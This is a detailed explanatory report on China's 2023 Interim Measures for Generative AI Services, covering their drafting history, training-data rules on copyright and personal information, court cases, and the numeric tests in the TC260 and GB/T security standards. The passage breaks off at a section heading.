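# China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services and their training data rules

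## What do the Interim Measures cover, and how did the text change before it was adopted?

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services ("the Measures") are a Chinese regulation on AI services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public. They took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting. Six other bodies co-signed the Measures: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency; the national broadcasting regulator; and the four ministries responsible for education, public security, science and technology, and industry and information technology. The official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), has 24 articles. Many of them concern what a service may generate and how a company must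 treat its users. Article 7 covers the data used to train the models.

The Measures are a departmental rule, which is binding but ranks below the statutes of the national legislature and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), describes China's AI rules in general as departmental rules and lower-ranking documents within a framework of basic laws.

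Article 1 names four such laws as the basis of the Measures. The Cybersecurity Law sets security duties for network operators, including the handling of unlawful content. The Data Security Law requires organisations to protect data according to its importance. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, is the general privacy statute. The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, unlike the other three, is meant to promote research. The Measures also rely heavily on these statutes for enforcement, because Article 21 requires the authorities to look to them first for penalties.

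### Who is bound

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to offer content-generating services to the public in mainland China. Under Article 22, these organisations and people are "providers", even if they offer the service through a programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another company's model. The Measures do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

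A company that releases a chatbot app for anyone to download is a provider, whether it trained the model itself or rents one through an API. A bank is exempt if it gives its own staff an assistant for drafting memos, but not if it puts the same assistant into its customers' mobile app. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), another Han Kun commentary, describes the exemption as a real relief for firms that wanted internal tools but worried about compliance.

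A laboratory with an unreleased model is also outside the Measures, though on a plain reading of the text this is closer to a postponement than a pardon. Article 7 covers pre-training, which happens before any release, and the Measures have no transitional clause for data collected earlier. So a laboratory that later opens its model to the public would have to answer for data it gathered while it was exempt. (PIPL and the other statutes bind it in the meantime anyway.)

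Foreign services are a fourth case. Article 20 allows the CAC to have other agencies take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules. 段 and colleagues take these measures to include blocking access. They add that a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own public product must itself comply or risk penalties.

Article 22 defines "technology", "provider" and "user" but not "public", so a company that sells model access only to other businesses cannot tell from the text alone whether the Measures apply to it.

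### Two earlier rules and a quick draft

The Measures build on two earlier sets of CAC rules. The algorithm recommendation provisions, in force since March 2022, cover the software that ranks search results and fills news and video feeds. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, cover synthetic voices, images and text. Under both, according to 解 and colleagues, services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the regulator. Article 17 of the Measures requires providers of such services to follow the 2022 filing procedure, and Article 12 applies the 2023 labelling duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a research institute in Washington, judged information control to be a central goal of all three sets of rules.

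OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, weeks before the deep synthesis provisions took effect, and Chinese internet companies hurried to build rivals. The CAC published a draft of the Measures on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments until 10 May. Its leadership meeting approved the Measures on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed. The heads of the seven bodies signed them on 10 July, and the final text was published on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. These dates don't show whether the wording changed mostly in the thirteen days in May or in the following weeks, while the CAC was getting the other six bodies' consent.

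In its questions and answers, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the CAC gave three reasons for acting. The first was an instruction from a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, to value the development of artificial general intelligence, foster innovation and guard against risks. The second was that the technology had brought false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems and bias. The third was that the Measures would help carry out the four statutes. The Politburo meeting took place on 28 April 2023, after the draft came out, so it is a better explanation for the final text than for the decision to regulate.

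### What changed between April and July

The most important change to the training data rules was to replace a guarantee with a duty of effort. The April draft required providers to "guarantee" the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their data. The final Article 7 requires them to take effective measures to improve the quality of the data and to strengthen those same four properties. No provider could have met the draft requirement for text scraped from much of the internet, since a single false page would have been a breach. Under the final text, a provider can show its effort with records of what it filtered and checked.

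Other lines of Article 7 changed less. The draft forbade training data that infringed intellectual property, while the final text forbids the provider to infringe the rights of others, which shifts the focus from the dataset's contents to the provider's conduct. The final text also extends the requirement for lawful sources to foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their products.

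The final text allows personal information to be used with consent or on another ground provided by law. This was probably not much of a concession compared with the April draft, although Zhong Lun's *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)*, a law firm's commentary on that draft, mentions only consent. The draft seems to have included the other grounds too, 段 and colleagues do not list the clause among the relaxations, and a departmental rule could not have cancelled grounds that PIPL grants.

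Outside Article 7 the differences are easier to see side by side. They follow the article-by-article comparison in Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023).

| Matter | April draft (21 articles) | Final text (24 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using products to serve the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public; express exemption for research and internal use (Art. 2) |
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
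| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that can shape opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Real names | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | No such clause |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden (Art. 11) | No such clause |
| Unlawful output | Retraining or similar steps within three months to stop a repeat (Art. 15) | Retraining or similar steps, no deadline, plus a report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
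| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious or uncorrected breaches where no statute set a penalty (Art. 20) | No fine of its own; warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service (Art. 21) |
| Promotion of the industry | One article (Art. 3) | Two longer articles on innovation, computing power and public training data (Arts. 5 and 6) |

Most of the changes favour the companies, but some give less relief than they appear to. The fines removed from the draft were small for a large internet company, and the statutes named in Article 21 still impose their own fines. 段 and colleagues warn that real-name duties can still apply under other rules if a company uses generative AI within an ordinary internet information service. They also count transparency among the relaxations, because the draft's Article 17 had a long list of facts that providers must disclose on request. Much of that list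 remains in the final Article 19, which requires providers to explain to inspectors the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and their algorithms.

The text became stricter in a few places. The final version added a duty to report unlawful output to the authorities and a power to act against foreign services. Article 4, which applied only to service providers in the April draft, now also applies to users.

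### Who asked for the changes

The comments companies sent to the CAC are largely unknown. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, a guest article for the Future of Privacy Forum written after comments had closed, Zeng pointed to public statements by industry participants and legal experts as a guide to what their comments probably contained. Zhong Lun's commentary is one of these statements, and it is specific enough to compare with the adopted text.

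The firm objected that no provider could promise "true and accurate" output, because such systems often get facts wrong and their inner workings are too opaque to control. The final text dropped this requirement. The firm complained that the draft put every content duty on providers and none on users, and Article 4 now includes users. It noted that the word "public" seemed to exclude internal use and research, though this was uncertain. Article 2 of the final text explicitly exempts them, so the exemption was partly a clarification of the draft rather than a reversal. The firm also asked whether a service sold only to businesses counts as public, but got no answer.

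A match between a complaint and a change does not prove that one caused the other. 段 and colleagues are confident that the CAC absorbed a wide range of public feedback, and they describe the three-month deadline as widely disputed, but their firm had an interest in the matter because it had published its own suggestions on the draft. They are more careful about particular clauses. They suggest that the real-name duty may have been dropped because people converse with a chatbot rather than publish on it, and because a company that sells access through an API could hardly check the identity of every end user. They also guess that the new principle of graded regulation may come from the European Union's draft AI Act.

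They also place the encouragement of domestic chips and shared computing power in the context of American limits on what Chinese companies can buy. This context is hard to dispute, and Article 6 does encourage independent innovation in chips, but it explains the promotional articles better than why a particular duty was dropped. The best-documented cause of the general change in tone is the Politburo's instruction, since the CAC itself put it first.

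### What "interim" has meant so far

The April draft did not have "interim" (暂行) in its title. Chinese regulators use the word when they consider a matter unsettled and expect to revise the rules after some experience with them. It does not make the rules weaker or give them an expiry date. Article 24 sets only a start date, and the Measures are still in force more than three years later.

Regulators have added other rules around the Interim Measures, including measures in 2026 on AI services that imitate human companions and conversation partners. The closest thing to a successor is a draft rewrite of the general rules on Internet Information Services, which date from 2000. The Cyberspace Administration of China opened a second round of comments on the draft, from 3 July to 2 August 2026, in its *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026). The draft has 94 articles, and MLex's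 *China seeks to rewrite internet rulebook, expand AI and platform oversight* (2026) describes it as an attempt at a single compliance framework.

One new section covers "intelligent information services", meaning internet information services that use AI. Providers would have to manage generated content by technical and human means and label it, and maliciously removing or forging the labels would be prohibited, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). The draft would also ban forcing people to use AI services and strengthen the response to serious AI risks, according to the official summary in Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026).

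The Internet Information Services rules are an administrative regulation, which ranks above the Measures. If the State Council adopts the draft, its duties on AI content will therefore prevail in any conflict. But neither account lists a duty on training data or a repeal of the Measures, and if the draft itself has neither, Article 7 will remain in force.

A comprehensive AI law could replace much more, but it has been slow to arrive. The government announced its plan for one in June 2023, and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* reported that a first draft was expected in late 2024. On 31 July 2026, an NDRC spokesman was still promising to speed up the law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, similarly promised "basic, comprehensive" legislation on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*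 (2026) reported the remark a day later and noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI. The legislature's standing committee met that week. The agenda in Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026) included Antarctic activities, state-owned assets and tax collection, but no AI bill.

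## What must a provider show about the sources, copyright and personal information in its training data?

Article 7 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers both pre-training and later fine-tuning, which the English text calls "optimization training". Its first three duties concern lawful sources, intellectual property and personal information. The Measures do not define a lawful source. A provider has to look to the Copyright Law for the duty on intellectual property and to the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) for the duty on personal information. Chinese courts have not yet agreed on what the Copyright Law means for training.

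### Where the data came from

"Lawful source" can mean that the provider itself obtained the data lawfully, or that everyone who held the data before it did so too. Even the narrower first reading excludes some scraped data, because Chinese courts have judged scraping under competition law for years. Since its 2025 revision, Article 13 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law has prohibited taking another company's lawfully held data by improper means, such as bypassing technical barriers. *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, by the Han Kun lawyers 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), says the courts mainly test whether the scraper's product substantially replaces the service it took the data from. It cites a Shenzhen case in which the defendant scraped a platform's simulated stock-trading data and sold its members a "clone" service for placing real orders. The court awarded 19.5 million yuan. A chatbot trained on millions of web pages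 rarely replaces any one of them so directly, so the ban on bypassing technical barriers probably matters more for model training.

The basic security standard lists the documents a provider needs to comply with the rule: a licence for an open-source dataset, a collection record for scraped pages, a contract for purchased data and users' authorisation for their inputs.

These records also help a provider whose own dataset is stolen. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued an opinion on AI disputes, the *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). The opinion directs courts to protect developers' rights in data they have lawfully collected, derived, bought or licensed. *“说法”特别策划——为创新护航 为安全划界* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gives the example of a company that spent nearly three years recording speech, then found part of its dataset available for download on another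 firm's website.

### Building on someone else's model

The duty to use foundation models with lawful sources is just as vague. It could mean that the provider needs a valid licence for the model, or that the model's developer must have trained it lawfully. A company that rents a model through an API can produce its contract but usually can't see the training data, so under the broader reading it would need proof it has no way to get.

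In practice, filing substitutes for direct evidence about the training data of a third party's model. The February 2024 version of the basic security standard told providers building on such a model to choose one that its developer had already filed. But filing does not settle whether the training data infringes copyright, and a provider using a filed model can still be liable for what its service generates.

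A provider that uses free open-source components may also have nobody to pass the liability to. Under the opinion, courts may excuse developers who give away code modules and disclose their functions and safety risks, even if someone else's use of the code leads to infringement. The drafters reasoned that such developers earn nothing from the release and have little control over later users, according to Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026). It is unclear whether a model's trained weights count as a code module.

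### Does training infringe copyright?

The Measures do not create a copyright exception for training or settle whether training infringes copyright. Under the Copyright Law, that depends on whether training involves copying in the legal sense and, if so, whether an exception applies.

Article 10 of the Copyright Law defines reproduction as making one or more copies of a work, including by digitisation. 叶 and colleagues think a developer who scrapes works and stores them on a hard disk reproduces them. They would not say the same of works that only pass through memory during analysis, because Chinese law does not count such temporary copies as reproduction. This distinction probably helps few developers of large models, who tend to keep their datasets for later training runs and must be able to explain them to inspectors.

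The exceptions are in Article 24, which lists twelve permitted uses:

- private study, research or enjoyment
- quotation for comment or explanation
- news reporting
- reprinting other media's articles on current affairs
- publishing speeches made in public
- small-scale copying for teaching or scientific research
- use by state bodies in their official work
- preservation copies by libraries, archives and museums
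- free performances
- pictures of artworks in public places
- translation into the languages of China's ethnic minorities
- accessible versions for people with disabilities

A thirteenth item allows other uses "provided by laws and administrative regulations". Even a listed use must not interfere with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm its owner.

Commercial training fits none of the twelve specific exceptions in China's Copyright Law. The research exception comes closest, but training copies works in bulk and usually for profit, as 蒋 and 林 (2025) point out in *生成式人工智能语料训练的知识产权监管制度*. They suggest using the thirteenth item, which allows other exceptions set by laws or administrative regulations. Under it, the State Council could add a flexible exception for training to the law's implementing regulations. The seven bodies that signed the Measures could not have added one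 themselves, because the Measures are a departmental rule, not an administrative regulation.

Some scholars see another possible legal basis for unlicensed training in a 2011 policy document of the Supreme People's Court. It allowed judges, in special cases where innovation required it, to weigh the purpose of a use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market, much as American courts do. In *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, the Jincheng Tongda lawyers 蔡 and 邱 (2026) report the objection that these factors only help judges interpret the listed exceptions and cannot add new ones. They conclude that Article 24 does not cover unlicensed training.

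In a commentary that Yicai summarises, the drafters of the 2026 opinion set out both sides of the debate over whether fair use should cover training. Supporters say that training resembles human learning, does not interfere with the normal use of a work and does not usually reproduce it. They add that copyright owners are so scattered that asking each one for permission would be extremely expensive. Opponents reply that models sometimes do reproduce works or generate competing ones, that commercial and non-commercial training should be treated differently, and that current law does not allow the exception.

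The supporters' comparison with human learning is weaker than their cost argument, since a reader doesn't keep a complete copy of every book. The opponents' most serious worry is about the market. Rights holders told STAR Market Daily (2026), in *大模型“吃”了全网的语料 “合理使用”与侵权的边界如何划清？*, that models can produce substitutes in bulk and so weaken sales, subscriptions and licensing. This can happen even if no output copies a particular work.

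### What the courts have decided

Three Chinese cases dominate the debate. The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first on 8 February 2024. The defendant's website offered AI drawing through another company's model, and users who asked for Ultraman, a Japanese television hero, received pictures substantially similar to the protected character. According to 蔡 and 邱, the court held that the defendant had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. Relying on the Measures, it also found the defendant careless because the site had no complaints channel, did not warn users against infringement and did not label its pictures. The court ordered the defendant to block similar pictures, for example by filtering keywords, and to pay 10,000 yuan.

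The claimant also asked for the Ultraman material to be deleted from the training data. *给AI训练“喂语料”，版权账怎么算？* (Workers' Daily, 2026) reports that the court refused because there was no direct evidence that the defendant had trained on it. The defendant was renting the model, so it may have had no training data to delete.

The Hangzhou Internet Court was more open to training as fair use. Its judgment of 25 September 2024 concerned a platform where users could train a LoRA, a small add-on that adapts a large image model to a particular subject or style. Users trained add-ons on Ultraman pictures they had uploaded and published them, and other users then used these add-ons to generate infringing images. The court held the platform liable for assisting infringement, awarded 30,000 yuan, and ordered it to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons.

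The claimant had also asked for the deletion of all related material and data, and the court discussed training when it rejected this request. It said that training generally uses works to extract patterns, keeps them only temporarily and does not show them to the public. Training could therefore count as fair use unless there was evidence that it aimed to use a work's original expression, affected the work's normal use or unreasonably harmed the owner. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024, but the claimant had appealed on other points, and the appeal court expressly declined to comment on fair use. The fair use reasoning comes from a single first-instance court, which went beyond the list in Article 24.

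Accounts of the Shanghai case differ partly because the appeal court changed the reasoning. A user named Li trained two LoRA add-ons on more than twenty images of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and sold the add-ons through a platform. In November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court held that Li had infringed the rights of reproduction and online communication, both in gathering the images and in training, publishing and using the add-ons. 叶 and colleagues, writing before the appeal judgment, took this to mean that assembling a training dataset is itself unlawful copying.

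On 29 April 2026 the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court agreed that Li had infringed, but on narrower grounds. According to 蔡 and 邱, the court described the reproduction right as essentially a "right of re-presentation". On this view, feeding images into a LoRA add-on infringes the right only once the add-on generates something substantially similar to them, because it stores a statistical compression of the images and not the images themselves. The court cleared the platform, which had provided a technical service, screened add-ons before publication and acted promptly on complaints.

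This helps developers, but it may not cover their stored datasets. The court also defined a copy as a fixed version from which the work can be re-presented, directly or indirectly. A folder of downloaded novels appears to meet this definition, whatever the model later generates.

None of the three cases concerned a developer that had gathered works for its own pre-training. Illustrators brought a more direct test in the Beijing Internet Court when they sued over Trik, an image generator from the social media company Xiaohongshu. 蒋 and 林 listed the suit as pending in June 2025, and the surveys of Chinese case law by 叶 and colleagues in April 2026 and by 蔡 and 邱 in November 2026 mention no judgment in it.

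### The Supreme People's Court on proof

The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion left the question of training open. Li Jian, the judge who heads the court's intellectual property division, said views had differed widely during drafting, China Youth Daily reported in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). For now, the court plans to guide lower courts through reference cases and answers to judges' questions, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

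The opinion changes who must prove what. A copyright owner who sues a developer or provider must first show that the AI service generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence of the sources of its training data, the training process and how the model operates. Li explained that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence. Courts also consider the source of the training data when they divide liability among developers, providers and users, so the records a provider keeps for inspectors can help it in a private lawsuit.

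The claimant in Guangzhou could show similar pictures, and under the new rule it could have demanded more information about the training data. The rule is much less useful to an author who suspects that a model was trained on her novel but can't make it generate anything similar.

### Permission first?

Twenty-two publishing and media organisations, including the Encyclopedia of China Publishing House, jointly called in May 2026 for licensed collections of training data under the principle "permission first, use afterwards". Some books now carry a notice forbidding AI training, although an editor told Workers' Daily that such a notice can hardly prevent it. Zhang Hongbo of the China Written Works Copyright Society wants developers to pay for commercial training and proposes package licences through collecting societies, which manage rights for many authors. The copyright authorities have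 made training data a focus of their 2026 enforcement campaign.

Liu Xiaochun, who directs an internet law research centre at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, replied in the same article that placing every duty at the training stage would raise the cost of rights checks for small and medium-sized firms. She would tackle infringing output first, because the harm is easier to see and measure. She would also amend the law so that training not aimed at a particular work does not infringe. 叶 and colleagues report that Du Changhui, vice-president of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, took a similar view in 2025, saying that the law should favour access to data during pre-training and give more weight to owners' rights once a model generates and spreads content.

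The cost argument is strongest for a firm that builds a large general dataset. Many small firms only fine-tune an existing model on specialised material, which often has few owners. The law professor Li Zonghui told Shanghai Securities News that collective licences would suit this kind of training well (*南京航空航天大学李宗辉：训练数据来源是判定AI侵权重要标尺*, 2026).

There is little sign so far of a licensing market for training data in China. In August 2026, STAR Market Daily reported that no large paid deals had become public. One publishing employee described publishers as mostly passive on the subject.

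### Personal information without a "legitimate interests" ground

PIPL Article 13 gives seven grounds for processing personal information:

1. the person's consent
2. necessity for a contract with the person, or for managing staff under lawful employment rules
3. necessity for a legal duty
4. a public health emergency, or an urgent need to protect life, health or property
5. news reporting in the public interest, within reasonable limits
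6. information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits
7. other circumstances in laws and administrative regulations

A company that scrapes the web has no contract with the people whose data it collects, and no emergency or legal duty requires it to train a model. In practice, its only legal grounds under China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) are consent, which it can't realistically get from millions of strangers, and the provision for information that is already public. European law also lets a company process data for its own "legitimate interests" if the individual's interests do not outweigh them. PIPL has no such general ground, so a Chinese developer cannot justify using a leaked customer list by arguing that its model's benefits outweigh the intrusion.

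Article 27 of PIPL lets a company process personal information that people have published themselves or that is otherwise lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person expressly refuses. The company needs consent if the processing would have a major effect on the person's rights. PIPL does not define "reasonable scope".

The opinion applies this rule to training. Courts should generally find no infringement if a developer stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. To judge the scope, they should consider whether the model needs the information, how sensitive it is, and what use the person could have expected when publishing it. According to the court's explanatory note, training on users' posts after promising not to may exceed the scope. The lawyer 游 (2026) discusses the note in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*. It is less clear how people could refuse a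 crawler they don't know about.

PIPL sets stricter rules for sensitive information, which includes biometric data, health, finances, whereabouts and anything about children under 14. Article 28 requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict protection. If a company relies on consent, Article 29 requires separate consent, so a general clause in a platform's terms of service is not enough. PIPL is unclear on whether this requirement still applies to a face or an illness that someone has made public.

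In its note, the court asks developers to take more care with such material and leaves judges to assess the risk in each case. 游 thinks the court wanted to allow more but was constrained by the statute, and he expects developers to keep hiding what they trained on. The opinion is firmer about voices. Under it, training on someone's voice without consent to produce a recognisable imitation infringes that person's rights, unless another law allows it.

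### A forum archive as an example

Suppose a provider wants to scrape a forum archive containing a chapter of a recent novel, a biography of a well-known actor and a patient's post about her treatment. Under the basic security standard, the provider should not collect any of it if the forum's instructions to crawlers exclude the archive. Getting round a login barrier could also breach competition law. If the archive is open, the provider should record its web address and the date of collection.

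An open page still does not give the provider any rights in the novel. A fan may have posted the chapter without permission, and even the author's own post is not a licence for training. The Hangzhou court's reasoning would help the provider, as would the Shanghai appeal judgment if the model never generates anything similar to the chapter. Neither gives it a secure right to store the text, so buying a licence or leaving the chapter out is safer.

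For the biography, Article 27 probably covers the actor's name, films and published career history, unless the actor has objected. It does not cover a leaked home address. Copyright separately protects the biographer's wording, but not the facts.

The patient's post is the riskiest of the three. She published it herself, but it concerns her health, and she probably wanted advice from other patients and didn't expect a company to train on it. Under the cautious reading of PIPL, the provider needs her separate consent, while under the court's case-by-case approach it would have to argue that the use was reasonable. If she also describes her brother's illness, the provider has no obvious ground for using that information, because he didn't make it public. Deleting the post is the simplest solution. Removing her username may not be enough, because a rare diagnosis and the name of a hospital could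 still identify her.

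## How are data quality and "core socialist values" turned into tests?

The Measures also require training data to be of good quality and the model's answers to be politically acceptable. The text issued by the Chinese central government gives no numbers for these duties. Article 7(4) requires providers to take effective measures to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data, but not to guarantee them. Article 8 covers manual labelling, in which people mark up examples for a model to learn from. It requires providers to write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and spot-check their work.

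Article 4 requires services to uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve, which runs from prosperity and democracy to integrity and friendliness. It also lists prohibited content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything that harms the nation's image. The Chinese text says that services "must not generate" (不得生成) such content, words missing from the usual English translation. Article 4 also requires effective measures against discrimination, from designing algorithms and choosing training data to running the service.

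Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, so it probably can't defend an unlawful answer by pointing out that a user asked for it. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and spreading it, correct the model, and report to the authorities.

### When a true answer is unacceptable

Accuracy and political acceptability often require excluding the same content, such as a fabricated report of a disaster. They conflict when a true statement harms the nation's image, because Article 4 has no exception for true statements. The ban on prohibited content is also absolute, while providers only have to take effective measures to improve accuracy. A cautious provider will therefore give up some accuracy before it risks generating prohibited content.

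Training data raises the same problem. Filtering out every account of a protest or a dissident makes the data less diverse, so the model's answers about those subjects will be less informed or made up.

### From duties to numbers

The numbers come from the basic security standard. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first version, TC260-003, as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025 and is available in English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of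 Public Security helped draft it.

Under the current version, a provider first samples each source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not collect from that source. The provider samples again after collection and must not train on a source that exceeds the same limit.

"Illegal and unhealthy" mainly covers 29 risks listed in an appendix. Eight concern the core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights. Copyright infringement is one of the commercial violations, so a site full of pirated novels could fail the 5% test even if it had no political content.

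The provider must then use several sources for each language and each type of data. A provider that uses foreign data, which here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion. The standard doesn't specify that proportion.

Assessors check the records behind the data by sampling at least 1,000 items that the provider collected itself and looking for a timestamp and a source. They check 100 items for material whose owners had forbidden its collection. They also sample at least 10% of the open datasets and of the purchase records. Every sampled item has to pass.

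The provider must filter all its data before training. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, by hand. At least 96% must be free of the listed risks, so up to 160 texts in a sample of 4,000 may contain prohibited content. Software also checks at least 10% of each type, and at least 98% of those items must pass. The test for personal information allows no failures. Assessors draw 4,000 items from the whole dataset, and every item that contains personal information needs consent or another legal ground. A model trained on web pages probably could not meet this requirement if it were applied literally.

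The provider must appoint someone responsible for copyright, adopt a policy for managing it and open a channel for complaints about it. Labellers must pass an assessment, and nobody may review their own labelling task. A reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model safer, but need only check a sample of the labels that teach it ordinary tasks.

The tests of output need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and three sets of questions, updated monthly:

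- at least 2,000 questions that might draw out any of the 31 risks (the 29 above, plus inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information)
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs"

Assessors give the model at least 1,000 questions from the first set and judge the answers by hand. They run another test of at least 1,000 questions with software. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of 300 it should answer.

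An ordinary factual mistake doesn't count against a general chatbot in these tests unless it is also harmful or falls under another risk. The standard requires technical measures to improve accuracy but sets no pass mark for them. It describes accuracy partly as agreement with scientific common sense and "mainstream perception".

### What changed between the versions

Most of the percentages stayed the same. The changes concern how much the assessors sample and which clauses remain.

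| Matter | TC260-003 (February 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a source | 5%, before and after collection | Same |
| Hand check of training data | 4,000 items from the whole dataset; 96% clean | 4,000 items of each type; 96% clean |
| Software check of training data | 10% of the whole dataset; 98% clean | 10% of each type; 98% clean |
| Output tests | Three of 1,000 questions (by hand, by keywords, by classifier); 90% each | Two of 1,000 questions (by hand, by software); 90% each |
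| Refusal tests | 300 questions of each kind; at least 95% and at most 5% refused | Same |
| Information that China blocks online | Not allowed in training data | No such clause |
| Copyright | Screening for infringement before training | General duty not to infringe; no screening clause |
| Another company's foundation model | Only if already filed | No such clause |
| Users who enter prohibited content | Suspension or similar steps after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and announces its own limits |

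The clause on blocked information affected accuracy by excluding true reports just because China's internet filters blocked them. Its removal in the 2025 version does not make those reports safe to use, because the 5% limit and the filtering duty still apply. The 2025 version also dropped a recommendation to publish a summary of copyrighted material in the training data.

The 2025 version also moved some of the numbers out of the main text. The 5% source limit and the 90% pass rate for output are still there, but the other percentages, the sample sizes and the sizes of the question sets are in an appendix marked "for reference". In 2024 the percentages were requirements in the main text, although the sizes of the keyword list and question sets were only recommendations.

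### An example with numbers

Suppose a provider samples 1,000 posts from a forum and flags 60 of them. That is 6%, which is over the limit, so the provider must leave out the whole forum, including the clean posts. If it had flagged 50, it could have collected the forum and filtered it.

The standard sets no minimum sample size for this step, and a small sample can give a misleading result. If the provider had flagged 6 posts out of 100, the true share could plausibly be between about 3% and 12%. With 60 out of 1,000, the range would be about 4.5% to 7.5%.

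The provider trains its model on other sources and tests it:

| Test | Result | Needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged by hand | 930 of 1,000 clean | At least 900 | Pass |
| Answers judged by software | 915 of 1,000 clean | At least 900 | Pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 290 of 300 refused | At least 285 | Pass |
| Questions it should answer | 18 of 300 refused | At most 15 | Fail |

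A model fails the test if it is too cautious. A provider can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics, because the chatbot must answer some of them.

A model also should not be able to pass with a filter alone, because the standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces before any other processing. The 90% test therefore applies to the raw answers, which pushes providers to change the model itself.

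### The companion standard on training data

A more detailed standard, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) repeats the 5% limit and the 96% and 98% checks. It also restores the copyright screening that the basic standard dropped. A provider that finds infringement before training must not use the data.

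Some of its rules go further, requiring each web sample to carry the address of its page and every training batch that uses foreign data to include domestic data. Each source must also supply at least 1% of its type of data. Read literally, this would limit all Chinese text, for example, to 100 sources, which would be absurd for a dataset drawn from thousands of websites. The testing section refers to each "kind" of source (每种数据来源), so the drafters may have meant broad categories such as websites and purchased data.

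Providers must check fine-tuning data for errors and confirm that it suits the purpose of the training. If they train on text generated by another AI model, they must record which model produced it and assess the risk of passing on false statements. Data used to align a model must agree with "human values or ethics". The standard recommends, but does not require, a separate check of prompts, labelled examples and other models' outputs for conflicts with those values.

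### Why providers follow a voluntary standard

The "T" in GB/T 45654 marks it as a recommended standard, so a provider does not break the law merely by departing from it. However, it supplies the criteria for the security assessment that Article 17 of the Measures requires. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as turning the goals of the Measures into concrete criteria for evaluation before release.

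TC260-003 told providers to assess themselves against every clause and submit the report when they filed their service. If the report was written in-house, three responsible people had to sign it, including the company's legal representative. A provider that missed a requirement could explain why, show that another method worked equally well or give a plan for meeting it later. The 2025 version has no such procedure, but its introduction says that it supports filing, registration and testing. A company that ignores it would have to persuade the regulator some other way. CSET doubts that the authorities can fully enforce the stricter rules while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and updating their models quickly.

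### Data from the state
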